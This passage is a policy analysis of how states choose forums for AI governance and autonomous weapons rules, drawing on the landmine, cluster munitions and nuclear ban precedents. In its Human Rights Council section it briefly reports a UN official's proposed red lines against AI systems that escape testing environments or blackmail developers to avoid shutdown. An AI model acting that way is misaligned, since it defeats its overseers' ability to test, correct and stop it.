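The United States has endorsed some international texts on AI and refused others. It declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, where, in Basu's account, Vice President JD Vance treated concern about safety as a hindrance. Four months later, it joined a G7 statement on using AI for economic growth. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures, while its delegation urged other countries to buy American chips and software.

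The United States accepted statements that encouraged the use of AI and refused one that it associated with regulation. The texts differed more than the forums did, since the Paris and New Delhi meetings belonged to the same summit series. A state that decides on each text separately is not forum shopping, because it is not choosing between forums.

The bilateral agreements are better evidence of forum shopping. In October 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that included a commitment to pro-innovation AI policies. In December it launched Pax Silica, a group of selected partners that works on supply chains for chips and AI. A Chinese research institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes such small groups as the American alternative to WAICO. Like the TRIPS-plus trade agreements, these arrangements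 let the United States ask for wording that would not pass a UN vote. The evidence is only moderate because the agreements are mainly about business and security, and nobody has shown that the United States first wanted the same wording in a larger forum.

US conduct in the G20 is harder to interpret. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, but over a dispute with South Africa unrelated to AI. When it took over the presidency for 2026, it announced a shorter agenda, with lighter regulation and new technologies among the themes. Holding the presidency lets a state influence what others discuss, so it can change a forum's output without leaving.

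The talks between the United States and China show why the test for forum shopping must consider motive. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and six months later their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A bilateral channel suited them because it involved no other nuclear power. But the Biden administration was also active in the UN, the G7 and the Council of Europe at the time, so there is little sign that it chose talks with China to escape a rule it expected elsewhere.

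### Russia's resolution and the divided vote

In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

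The draft's content looks mild. It supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), and it excludes military uses. One passage requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, wording that also appears in the American resolution of 2024.

The Russian text supporting the panel and the Dialogue got 79 votes, while the appointment of the panel's members had won 117. European governments had voted for the panel in February, so they can hardly have objected to its existence. The text's sponsor, or particular wording about the UN's role, must have mattered more to them.

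If Russia wanted a text that Western governments disliked, it had good reason to choose the Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass one. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that the supporters wanted a digital future without dictation from certain countries and corporations. But the Assembly had created both bodies, and resolutions about them would normally go there, so Russia may have been shopping for a majority or following routine.

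The vote also affects what the UN's bodies can become. On 24 November Guterres urged the Security Council to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and work towards a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States had already objected to this kind of development, and Russia's sponsorship made it easier for other governments to also vote no.

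### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

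The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so a text adopted there would cover the governments of nearly all the leading AI developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so the American government, which rejects central control of AI, could block any sentence, and so could Russia. Britain could instead publish a stronger Compact with whichever governments agreed, like the club in the five-state example, but it would cover fewer governments.

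Britain has not mentioned either calculation when discussing its choice. The simplest explanation is that Britain is about to chair the G20, and governments usually make use of a forum they chair, as Britain did with its own summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The grade would be higher if there were evidence that Britain had compared the G20 with the UN or the summit series and expected a better text from the G20.

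Britain's handling of its own AI legislation is more suggestive of forum shopping. *Business Quarter* reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Putting the G20 first delays the stronger instrument, because a British law could bind companies in Britain, while a G20 text could only be a joint promise. Ministers could reasonably reply that a law different from everyone else's would drive developers away, so the order does not show that they want the delay.

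### Competing proposals in the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council consists of 47 elected states and adopts non-binding resolutions by majority vote. When its session opened on 7 September 2026, countries were bringing competing proposals for governing AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The competing proposals show that governments disagree about the text, but since the sponsors all went to the Council, they don't show that any government preferred it to another forum.

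Habit could explain at least some of this activity. South Korea and a small group of partners from several regions have brought resolutions on new digital technologies to the Council since 2019. It would be forum shopping if a sponsor went to the Council because it had failed in New York, or because it expected the Council's focus on rights to produce a stricter text. The medicines dispute shows why a government might think that way, since developing countries used wording from health and human rights bodies in WTO talks.

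At the same session Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to agree on red lines. He was unusually specific about where a line might go. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Türk considers an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Türk directed the appeal to countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, a much smaller group than the Council's audience. The most important host, the United States, has stayed away from the Council since early 2025. A Council resolution could publicly endorse the idea, but the countries whose agreement Türk wants would have to negotiate elsewhere.

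### The EU and the middle powers

Countries such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and Britain have leading researchers and large markets, but depend heavily on foreign AI companies. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that these middle powers favour common international rules and non-binding instruments, and advises the EU to work with them to build an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Amazon and Microsoft supported its AI project.

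If the EU took that advice, its conduct would look like competitive regime creation, but so far it has worked through all of the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20 and the UN, and its member states supported the scientific panel. The EU also has less need to forum shop than most. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in its market, so it can influence them without winning a vote in any international forum. Middle powers have no law with comparable reach. They may prefer soft texts because they believe in them or because they can't get anything stronger, and their choice of forums would look the same either way.

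### Companies say more about their choices

Companies cannot vote in these forums, but they can choose which rules to accept and which authority to lobby. They are often more open than governments about their reasons. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was objecting to the code's text, and it remained subject to the Act.

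OpenAI came closer to forum shopping earlier that year, when it asked the US government to relieve developers of the many AI bills in state legislatures and offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal agencies instead. It preferred federal oversight because it expected lighter rules there. The choice was between levels of one country's government, so it is weak evidence about international forums, but a company with that preference has a reason to support whichever international forum its own government can control most easily.

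### Are states writing rules that conflict on purpose?

No case of strategic inconsistency is established in international AI governance.

Military exemptions are not an example of forum shopping, because the texts that contain them all leave the same gap. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. WAICO, the UN's two AI bodies and Russia's draft resolution are all limited to civilian or non-military uses. A government that wants to limit military AI cannot use any of these texts to do it.

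Definitions of AI do not provide an example of forum shopping either. The Council of Europe's treaty defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD does, which makes it harder for states to exploit differences between the two texts.

The phrase "human control" is the most likely source of a future conflict. Xi and Burnham both say that humans must keep control of AI. According to Chatham House, human control in China effectively means control by key Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The Manchester Compact is supposed to include independent checks, which a party body could not provide. If the G20 adopted one meaning and WAICO's guidelines another, a government could cite whichever text allowed what it was already doing. Neither forum has yet adopted a definition.

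## Can supporters of a ban succeed by leaving a blocked forum?

Supporters of bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons gave up on forums that worked by consensus and wrote their treaties elsewhere. Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons now face the same choice. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members failed again in November 2026 to start negotiating a treaty.

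### Three treaties made elsewhere

The convention dates from 1980 and has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. In May 1996 its members tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Armies could still use them if metal detectors could find them and if the mines either destroyed themselves after a time or lay in marked and guarded minefields.

That October, Canada hosted a conference for states that already supported a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return 14 months later to sign a treaty. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that also needs consensus, but its members never agreed to start negotiations. The United States joined Canada's process shortly before the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay.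 Two thirds of the states in Oslo could adopt a text, so the others didn't need US agreement. They refused both requests, and the United States did not sign.

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. When the convention's members could not agree to negotiate a ban in November 2006, Norway announced a separate process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Britain, which had used the weapons in Iraq five years earlier, arrived hoping to keep some of them but conceded during the conference.

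The supporters made concessions too. Members may still join military operations with allies that use cluster munitions. The treaty also allows a simple kind of autonomous weapon, because it exempts weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and attack a single target.

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons worked through the UN instead of a group of like-minded states. Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, and the 2015 conference ended without an agreed text. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference to negotiate a treaty. The conference, in which no nuclear-armed state took part, adopted a ban in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1.

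| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked forum | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; Conference on Disarmament | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews; Conference on Disarmament |
| New forum | Conferences led by Canada and its partners | Conferences led by Norway and its partners | UN conference called by the General Assembly |
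| Votes needed to adopt the text | Two thirds | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| Year adopted | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Members now | About 160 | About 110 | More than 70 |
| Main possessors outside | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | US, Russia, China, India, Israel, Brazil | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Each of these treaties is much stricter than anything the blocked forum had produced, and each took less than two years once its supporters had left.

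### Did the bans affect states that stayed out?

The first two bans changed what their own members did. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The nuclear ban has not removed any warheads, because none of its members had any.

The effect on holdouts is harder to establish. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines and fewer than 20 do now, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. American forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. President Obama adopted most of the treaty's rules outside Korea in 2014, and President Trump dropped that policy in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

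The treaty did not cause all of this restraint. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, partly in response to the same campaigners. Later policy changes suggest that stigma can make a holdout more careful in peacetime, but a new president or a war can quickly undo the effect. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

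Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and investors disliked the business. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of cluster munitions from its old stocks, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them in the war.

Evidence of an effect on holdouts is weakest for the nuclear ban. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

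In 2011 the United States and other holdouts from the cluster munitions treaty tried to negotiate a weaker protocol in the old forum. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The holdouts had most of the world's stocks, so even this partial ban could have removed a great many weapons. About 50 states opposed the draft because they feared it would make the remaining weapons seem legitimate, and the talks collapsed. Supporters of the strict treaty had blocked the protocol with the same consensus rule their opponents had used to block a ban. This may have left civilians worse off, since the holdouts kept their old weapons and some later reached Ukraine.

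### Members can leave as well

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments said they needed mines to deter an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and it prevents a member at war from withdrawing until the fighting ends.

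The five states that left the landmine treaty were about 3 per cent of its members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. But the five were among the members most likely to need mines. A ban is easiest to keep for a country that has no use for the weapon, so a treaty can have many members and restrain only a few of them.

The departures also made a new weapons treaty look less likely. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, wrote before the November conference that starting talks on autonomous weapons would be a strong sign that states could still agree to limit certain weapons.

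### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The convention's 128 parties discussed autonomous weapons informally at first, then set up a formal group of government experts in 2016 and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. They last added a protocol to the convention in 2003, on unexploded bombs and shells.

Supporters of a treaty hoped to open negotiations at the December 2021 review conference. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), the states agreed only to continue discussions. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States for the failure and reported that campaigners already thought they might need a separate process.

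In 2023 they gave the experts the narrower task of working to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described the aim as a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations on prohibitions.

The experts agreed on such a text in September 2026, although *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats doubted they would. Human rights groups criticised the text for weakening protection of civilians, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had pressed for many of the changes to the text. Someone familiar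 with the talks described the process to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

That account comes from *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He gives more detail about the talks than the news agencies do, but has a clear view of who is at fault.

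### What the General Assembly votes measure

In 2023, Austria and its partners also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where the one-third of UN members that have not joined the convention can vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Main request |
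|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Finish the draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Start negotiations under the convention |

The vote totals hardly changed in four years, although the requests became more demanding. The United States changed sides in 2025, as it later did on the UN's scientific panel. The five votes against on 29 October 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

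The 163 states, however, voted only to call on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines rather than a treaty. They also sent the matter back to a forum where Russia and the United States could each block it. This was probably necessary to win a large majority. Many governments want the military powers to take part, and a proposal to move the talks would have forced those governments to choose between the move and keeping those powers involved.

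Fewer states supported the more specific requests. Løvold reports that 130 countries had signalled support for a new treaty. At the November conference, about 100 backed binding rules, according to Reuters, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign reports a similar count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Only a dozen supported a one-year deadline for finishing the text. These counts are not strictly comparable, since some cover all UN members and others only those at the conference. Still, supporters should plan for a treaty with about 100 members at first rather than 163.

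### Summits without the main powers

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The summits cover every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, and produce voluntary texts. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the organisers invited every state except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

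About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use. The United States also launched its own voluntary declaration there, which more than 50 states have since joined. A similar number endorsed the Seoul summit's text in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Kenya plans to host the fourth in April 2027.

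According to *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, an article republished by Newswav, the absence of both powers helped make other countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears the other will exploit it.

The summits have allowed experts to propose stricter rules. In September 2025, an expert commission that advises the summits recommended barring AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI. But the fall in signatures weakens the argument that soft texts keep the great powers involved. Both powers refused the A Coruña text even though it asked for no binding commitment.

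### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Two drafts proposed before the review conference opened on 16 November 2026 called for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

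Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first morning. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over the rights of observers, mainly those of the European Union. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal view in Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). He said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, so delegates talked informally all week.

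Most states supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the changes that followed:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Every operative part was now in dispute |
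| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly set out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | Only part of the text would bind |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption had gone |
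| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions |

News agencies confirm the beginning and end of this sequence, but Løvold is the main source for the steps during the night. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

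A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding convention five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the mandate of November 2026 does not specify whether the instrument will be binding, and it requires consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore object when the experts finish their text, and again when the parent convention's members decide whether to make it a protocol.

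The new mandate is slightly stronger than the one from 2023, because the experts must now work on an instrument instead of a set of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that some people would view it less favourably. One diplomat took comfort in the short deadline and the fact that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

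Supporters accepted the text because they feared leaving with nothing. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said on the last day that no deal would be terrible for the world and for the UN. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a *Politico* report that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours for this reason. All four had spent months asking for a treaty. Their opponents would accept having no text, so a threat to walk out was far more credible from Russia than from Ireland.

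### Who was really blocking?

Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold holds both countries responsible. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States had little need to obstruct the talks while Russia was doing so. The United States had already proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

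Other governments may also have let Russia take the blame for blocking rules they opposed. According to the diplomats in *Politico*'s report, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. On 22 October, France and Germany joined about 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of a *Guardian* report. But four weeks later, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

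A consensus rule makes it easy for a government to support a treaty in public while expecting another state to block it. Nobody can tell what that government would have done if Russia had dropped its objections. In a forum that votes, France and Germany would have to accept the ban or refuse it openly.

The United States argues that the existing law of war makes new law unnecessary, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. In 2018 the United States also argued in the convention's talks that autonomy could save civilian lives by making weapons more accurate. It prefers guidelines that each government would apply to its own forces.

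Military competition also matters. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and CIGI reads the 2025 National Security Strategy as a promise to dominate the field. Partly autonomous drones can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operator, which makes them valuable in a war like Ukraine's.

Russia did not publish its position before the conference, and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. In earlier years, Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that the convention was the right forum. It voted against the Assembly's resolutions partly on the ground that they would undermine the talks in Geneva. Russia's defense of the convention's authority in New York is consistent with its later obstruction of the convention's work if it aims to keep the subject in a forum where it has a veto.

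The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, answers that existing law does not deal with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. A user may not know exactly what the weapon will attack, or when. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies is a moral problem that better technology cannot fix. Hinds also pointed out that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a war crime.

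The two sides disagree about principle as well as evidence. Supporters of a ban argue both that autonomous weapons make mistakes and that it is wrong for a machine to make the decision at all. A sufficiently accurate weapon would answer the first objection, and guidelines on testing might be enough. Accuracy makes no difference to the second objection, which only a ban would satisfy. The American reply deals only with mistakes.

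Even governments willing to accept a ban may disagree about which weapons it should cover. The *Guardian* counted China among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. But in a 2022 proposal, China called weapons unacceptable only if they had several features at once, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban defined this way would require China to give up almost nothing.

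### What supporters can do next

Campaigners called for a new process outside the convention even before the conference ended, and Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would "have to pursue them elsewhere". Governments have been more cautious. Rauf thinks many are increasingly prepared to leave, but expects a decision to depend on whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce anything. Nakamitsu wants governments to begin work on the new mandate immediately.

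The General Assembly could call a treaty conference, as it did for the nuclear ban. The Assembly counts only votes for and against, so even if it required a two-thirds majority, 100 votes in favour would be enough to overcome up to 50 against. Every UN member could take part, including Egypt, which has signed but never ratified the convention. Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair on the last day in Geneva after the talks had excluded several non-members. Discussions of these weapons had already expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI.

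An open conference would also admit opponents, who could propose loopholes and delay the work, although they could not block the result alone. The alternative is for a few governments to run the process and invite others who share their aim, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. The seven sponsors of the October proposal are an obvious core group. They would have to pay for the meetings and persuade others that the process was legitimate, but they could make prohibition the aim from the start. Regional groups could help recruit members. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes joint statements from Latin America and Africa that call for regulation.

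Timing may matter more than which of these routes supporters choose. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear bans, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. At that pace, supporters could have a text in early 2028 if they began now, but not until early 2030 if they waited for the convention's experts to report at the end of 2028.

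Supporters of a ban can start negotiating elsewhere without leaving the convention. Talks on cluster munitions continued under the convention for three years after the Dublin treaty. But the new mandate gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait, as the weak consensus text did in the five-state example, and diplomats with small staffs would struggle to attend both sets of meetings.

The threat of a separate treaty is unlikely to make Russia more flexible in Geneva, because Russia can ignore a treaty it does not join. The threat should work better on countries such as France, Germany and Britain, which care about their standing with the ban's supporters and would have to explain to their own voters why they stayed out. Britain's change of mind in Dublin is the best precedent for this.

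### A strong ban or a weak text?

A ban without the United States, Russia and probably China would leave out the largest military programmes. It would be strict but would cover much less of the activity than a text that included them. It would also not relieve the fear Brekelmans described, because members would still face rivals that had accepted no limits.

The states most exposed to that fear might never join. Ukraine said it was willing to accept a new protocol, according to the *Guardian*, but it has suspended the landmine treaty and depends on drones to hold its front line. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states would be giving up a weapon soon after regaining the right to use landmines. Supporters could offer these states exceptions or a long transition, but this would weaken the rule.

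Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatize than landmines. Investigators can photograph a mine in a field and often identify its maker. A drone that needs an operator to approve its targets may look the same as one that selects them itself, and a software update can remove the need for approval. An army accused of breaking a ban could usually say that a person had made the decision, and outsiders would rarely have the data to show otherwise. A treaty could require militaries to record who approved each attack, but this duty would not apply to states that stayed out of the treaty.

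But many future users of autonomous weapons are not great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, can be easy to buy or even to build. A treaty could oblige 100 governments to keep such weapons out of their own forces, forbid exports, and prosecute people who make them. The landmine ban achieved most of its results this way, through countries that had the weapon or could easily have got it. The nuclear ban could not do the same because its members had no nuclear weapons to give up.

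A text that the main powers join would be better if it changed what they did. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, but when it was adopted, no army had used these lasers in a significant way or come to rely on them. States might have agreed on autonomous weapons just as easily in 2014, but by November 2026 the weapons were already in use, as Brazil's delegate told the conference.

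The weak text now on offer looks much less valuable than the laser ban. It may turn out to be voluntary, it will not arrive before 2028, and any party can weaken it further. Supporters who give up a strict treaty to keep the powers involved would be relying on a commitment that neither the United States nor Russia has made.

The evidence therefore favours starting a separate treaty while staying in the Geneva talks. The treaty could slow the spread of autonomous weapons among its members and set a definition that armies and manufacturers elsewhere might adopt. It would probably do little to restrain Russia or the United States during a war, and supporters would lose credibility if they promised otherwise. Supporters should not automatically repeat the decision of 2011. If the military powers offer a narrow but binding rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, accepting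 it could save lives even if the treaty goes further.

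## Does fragmentation help or hinder strict rules?

Having more than one forum can help either supporters or opponents of strict rules. Supporters of the landmine ban succeeded because they could move negotiations to another forum, but opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can use the continuing talks in Geneva as a reason to wait. Scholars of regime complexes disagree about which effect is usually larger. Pratt attributes part of the disagreement to measurement, since some studies count conflicts between rules, others examine how easily institutions adapt, and few examine whether governments change their policies.

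### The case for a loose regime complex

The best-known defence of fragmentation comes from climate policy. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) argues that a regime complex can be more flexible and adaptable than any comprehensive treaty that is politically feasible. For example, states can make progress on forests or emissions trading without first agreeing on everything else. The paper compares the regime complex with a treaty that governments might accept, so it doesn't show that several institutions are better than an ideal treaty.

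A 2010 summary of their argument, the Belfer Center's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, gives three reasons why a single climate regime had not emerged. The problem has many different parts, the benefits may not justify the concessions each state would have to make, and governments resist changing arrangements they have already invested in. The summary also gives six criteria for judging a regime or regime complex:

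- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce each other.
- Accountability: participants have to meet certain standards and face sanctions if they fail.
- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and compliance is reasonable.
- Determinacy: the rules are clear and certain enough to support costly long-term investments.
- Sustainability: only a large shock could break up the arrangement or fundamentally change it.
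- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge, those who manage them have to answer for it, and both the rules and the terms of accountability can change.

Keohane and Victor thought the climate complex of 2010 ranked low on all six criteria. They also warned that dispersed institutions can multiply veto points, where someone can block a decision, and drift towards gridlock. Their defence of regime complexes therefore depends on conditions that their main example did not yet meet.

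Their main proposal was to link emissions trading systems among willing states. Linking suits a loose regime complex because a tonne of carbon dioxide cut by a small group is still a tonne less in the atmosphere. A prohibition that only some states follow may not bring a proportionate benefit. Prohibitions also depend heavily on determinacy, which can conflict with adaptability. A rule that several bodies can keep revising is hard to treat as absolute.

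### Some complexes are more fragmented than others

*The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three types of fragmentation by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their core rules conflict, and whether the main states support the same institutions.

| Type | Institutions | Core rules | Main states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
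| Synergistic | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Fit together | Support the same institutions | Ozone treaties |
| Cooperative | A core institution, with looser ties to the others | Do not openly conflict | Some stay outside the core but cooperate with it | Climate policy in 2009 |
| Conflictive | Largely unrelated | Conflict | Support different institutions | Plant genetic resources |

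Biermann and colleagues conclude that moderate fragmentation can have significant drawbacks and benefits, while high fragmentation probably makes governance less effective. AI governance has features of two types of fragmentation. Its general principles are mostly compatible, as in cooperative fragmentation, but it has no core institution for prohibitions and the main powers increasingly support different bodies, as in conflictive fragmentation.

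Defenders of small agreements say a few countries can negotiate faster and accept stricter rules than the whole world. Biermann and colleagues doubt that the early speed lasts. Rich countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone quickly, in 1987. Chlorofluorocarbon use was rising most sharply in 13 developing countries, but two years later only three of them, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela, had joined. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty's basic structure.

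The same history can support the opposite conclusion. The early agreement started small, but it gave states something to amend. Every UN member eventually joined, although the founders had to reopen the terms to achieve this.

Biermann and colleagues contrast "narrow-but-deep" agreements with "broad-but-shallow" ones. Broad agreements do better in economic models of climate policy because each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. For example, if a cut of *q* units costs *q*², two countries cutting 5 units each pay 50 in total, while one country cutting 10 units pays 100. This argument doesn't apply to most red lines, such as a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, because it makes little sense to ask each country to observe a small part of the ban.

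Biermann and colleagues also found only limited evidence that regulatory differences had caused a race to the bottom in environmental standards, though they expected the pressure to grow as rules became more expensive. The general question remains open. A later review chapter, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues' *Governance Fragmentation*, says only that the degree of fragmentation "might influence performance".

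### When overlapping bodies divide the work

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in 2014 that competition between overlapping institutions tends to produce a division of labour rather than permanent conflict. States that belong to two such institutions usually want to keep the benefits of both, so they have a reason to stop one from undermining the other. Each institution then concentrates on the tasks where it has an advantage.

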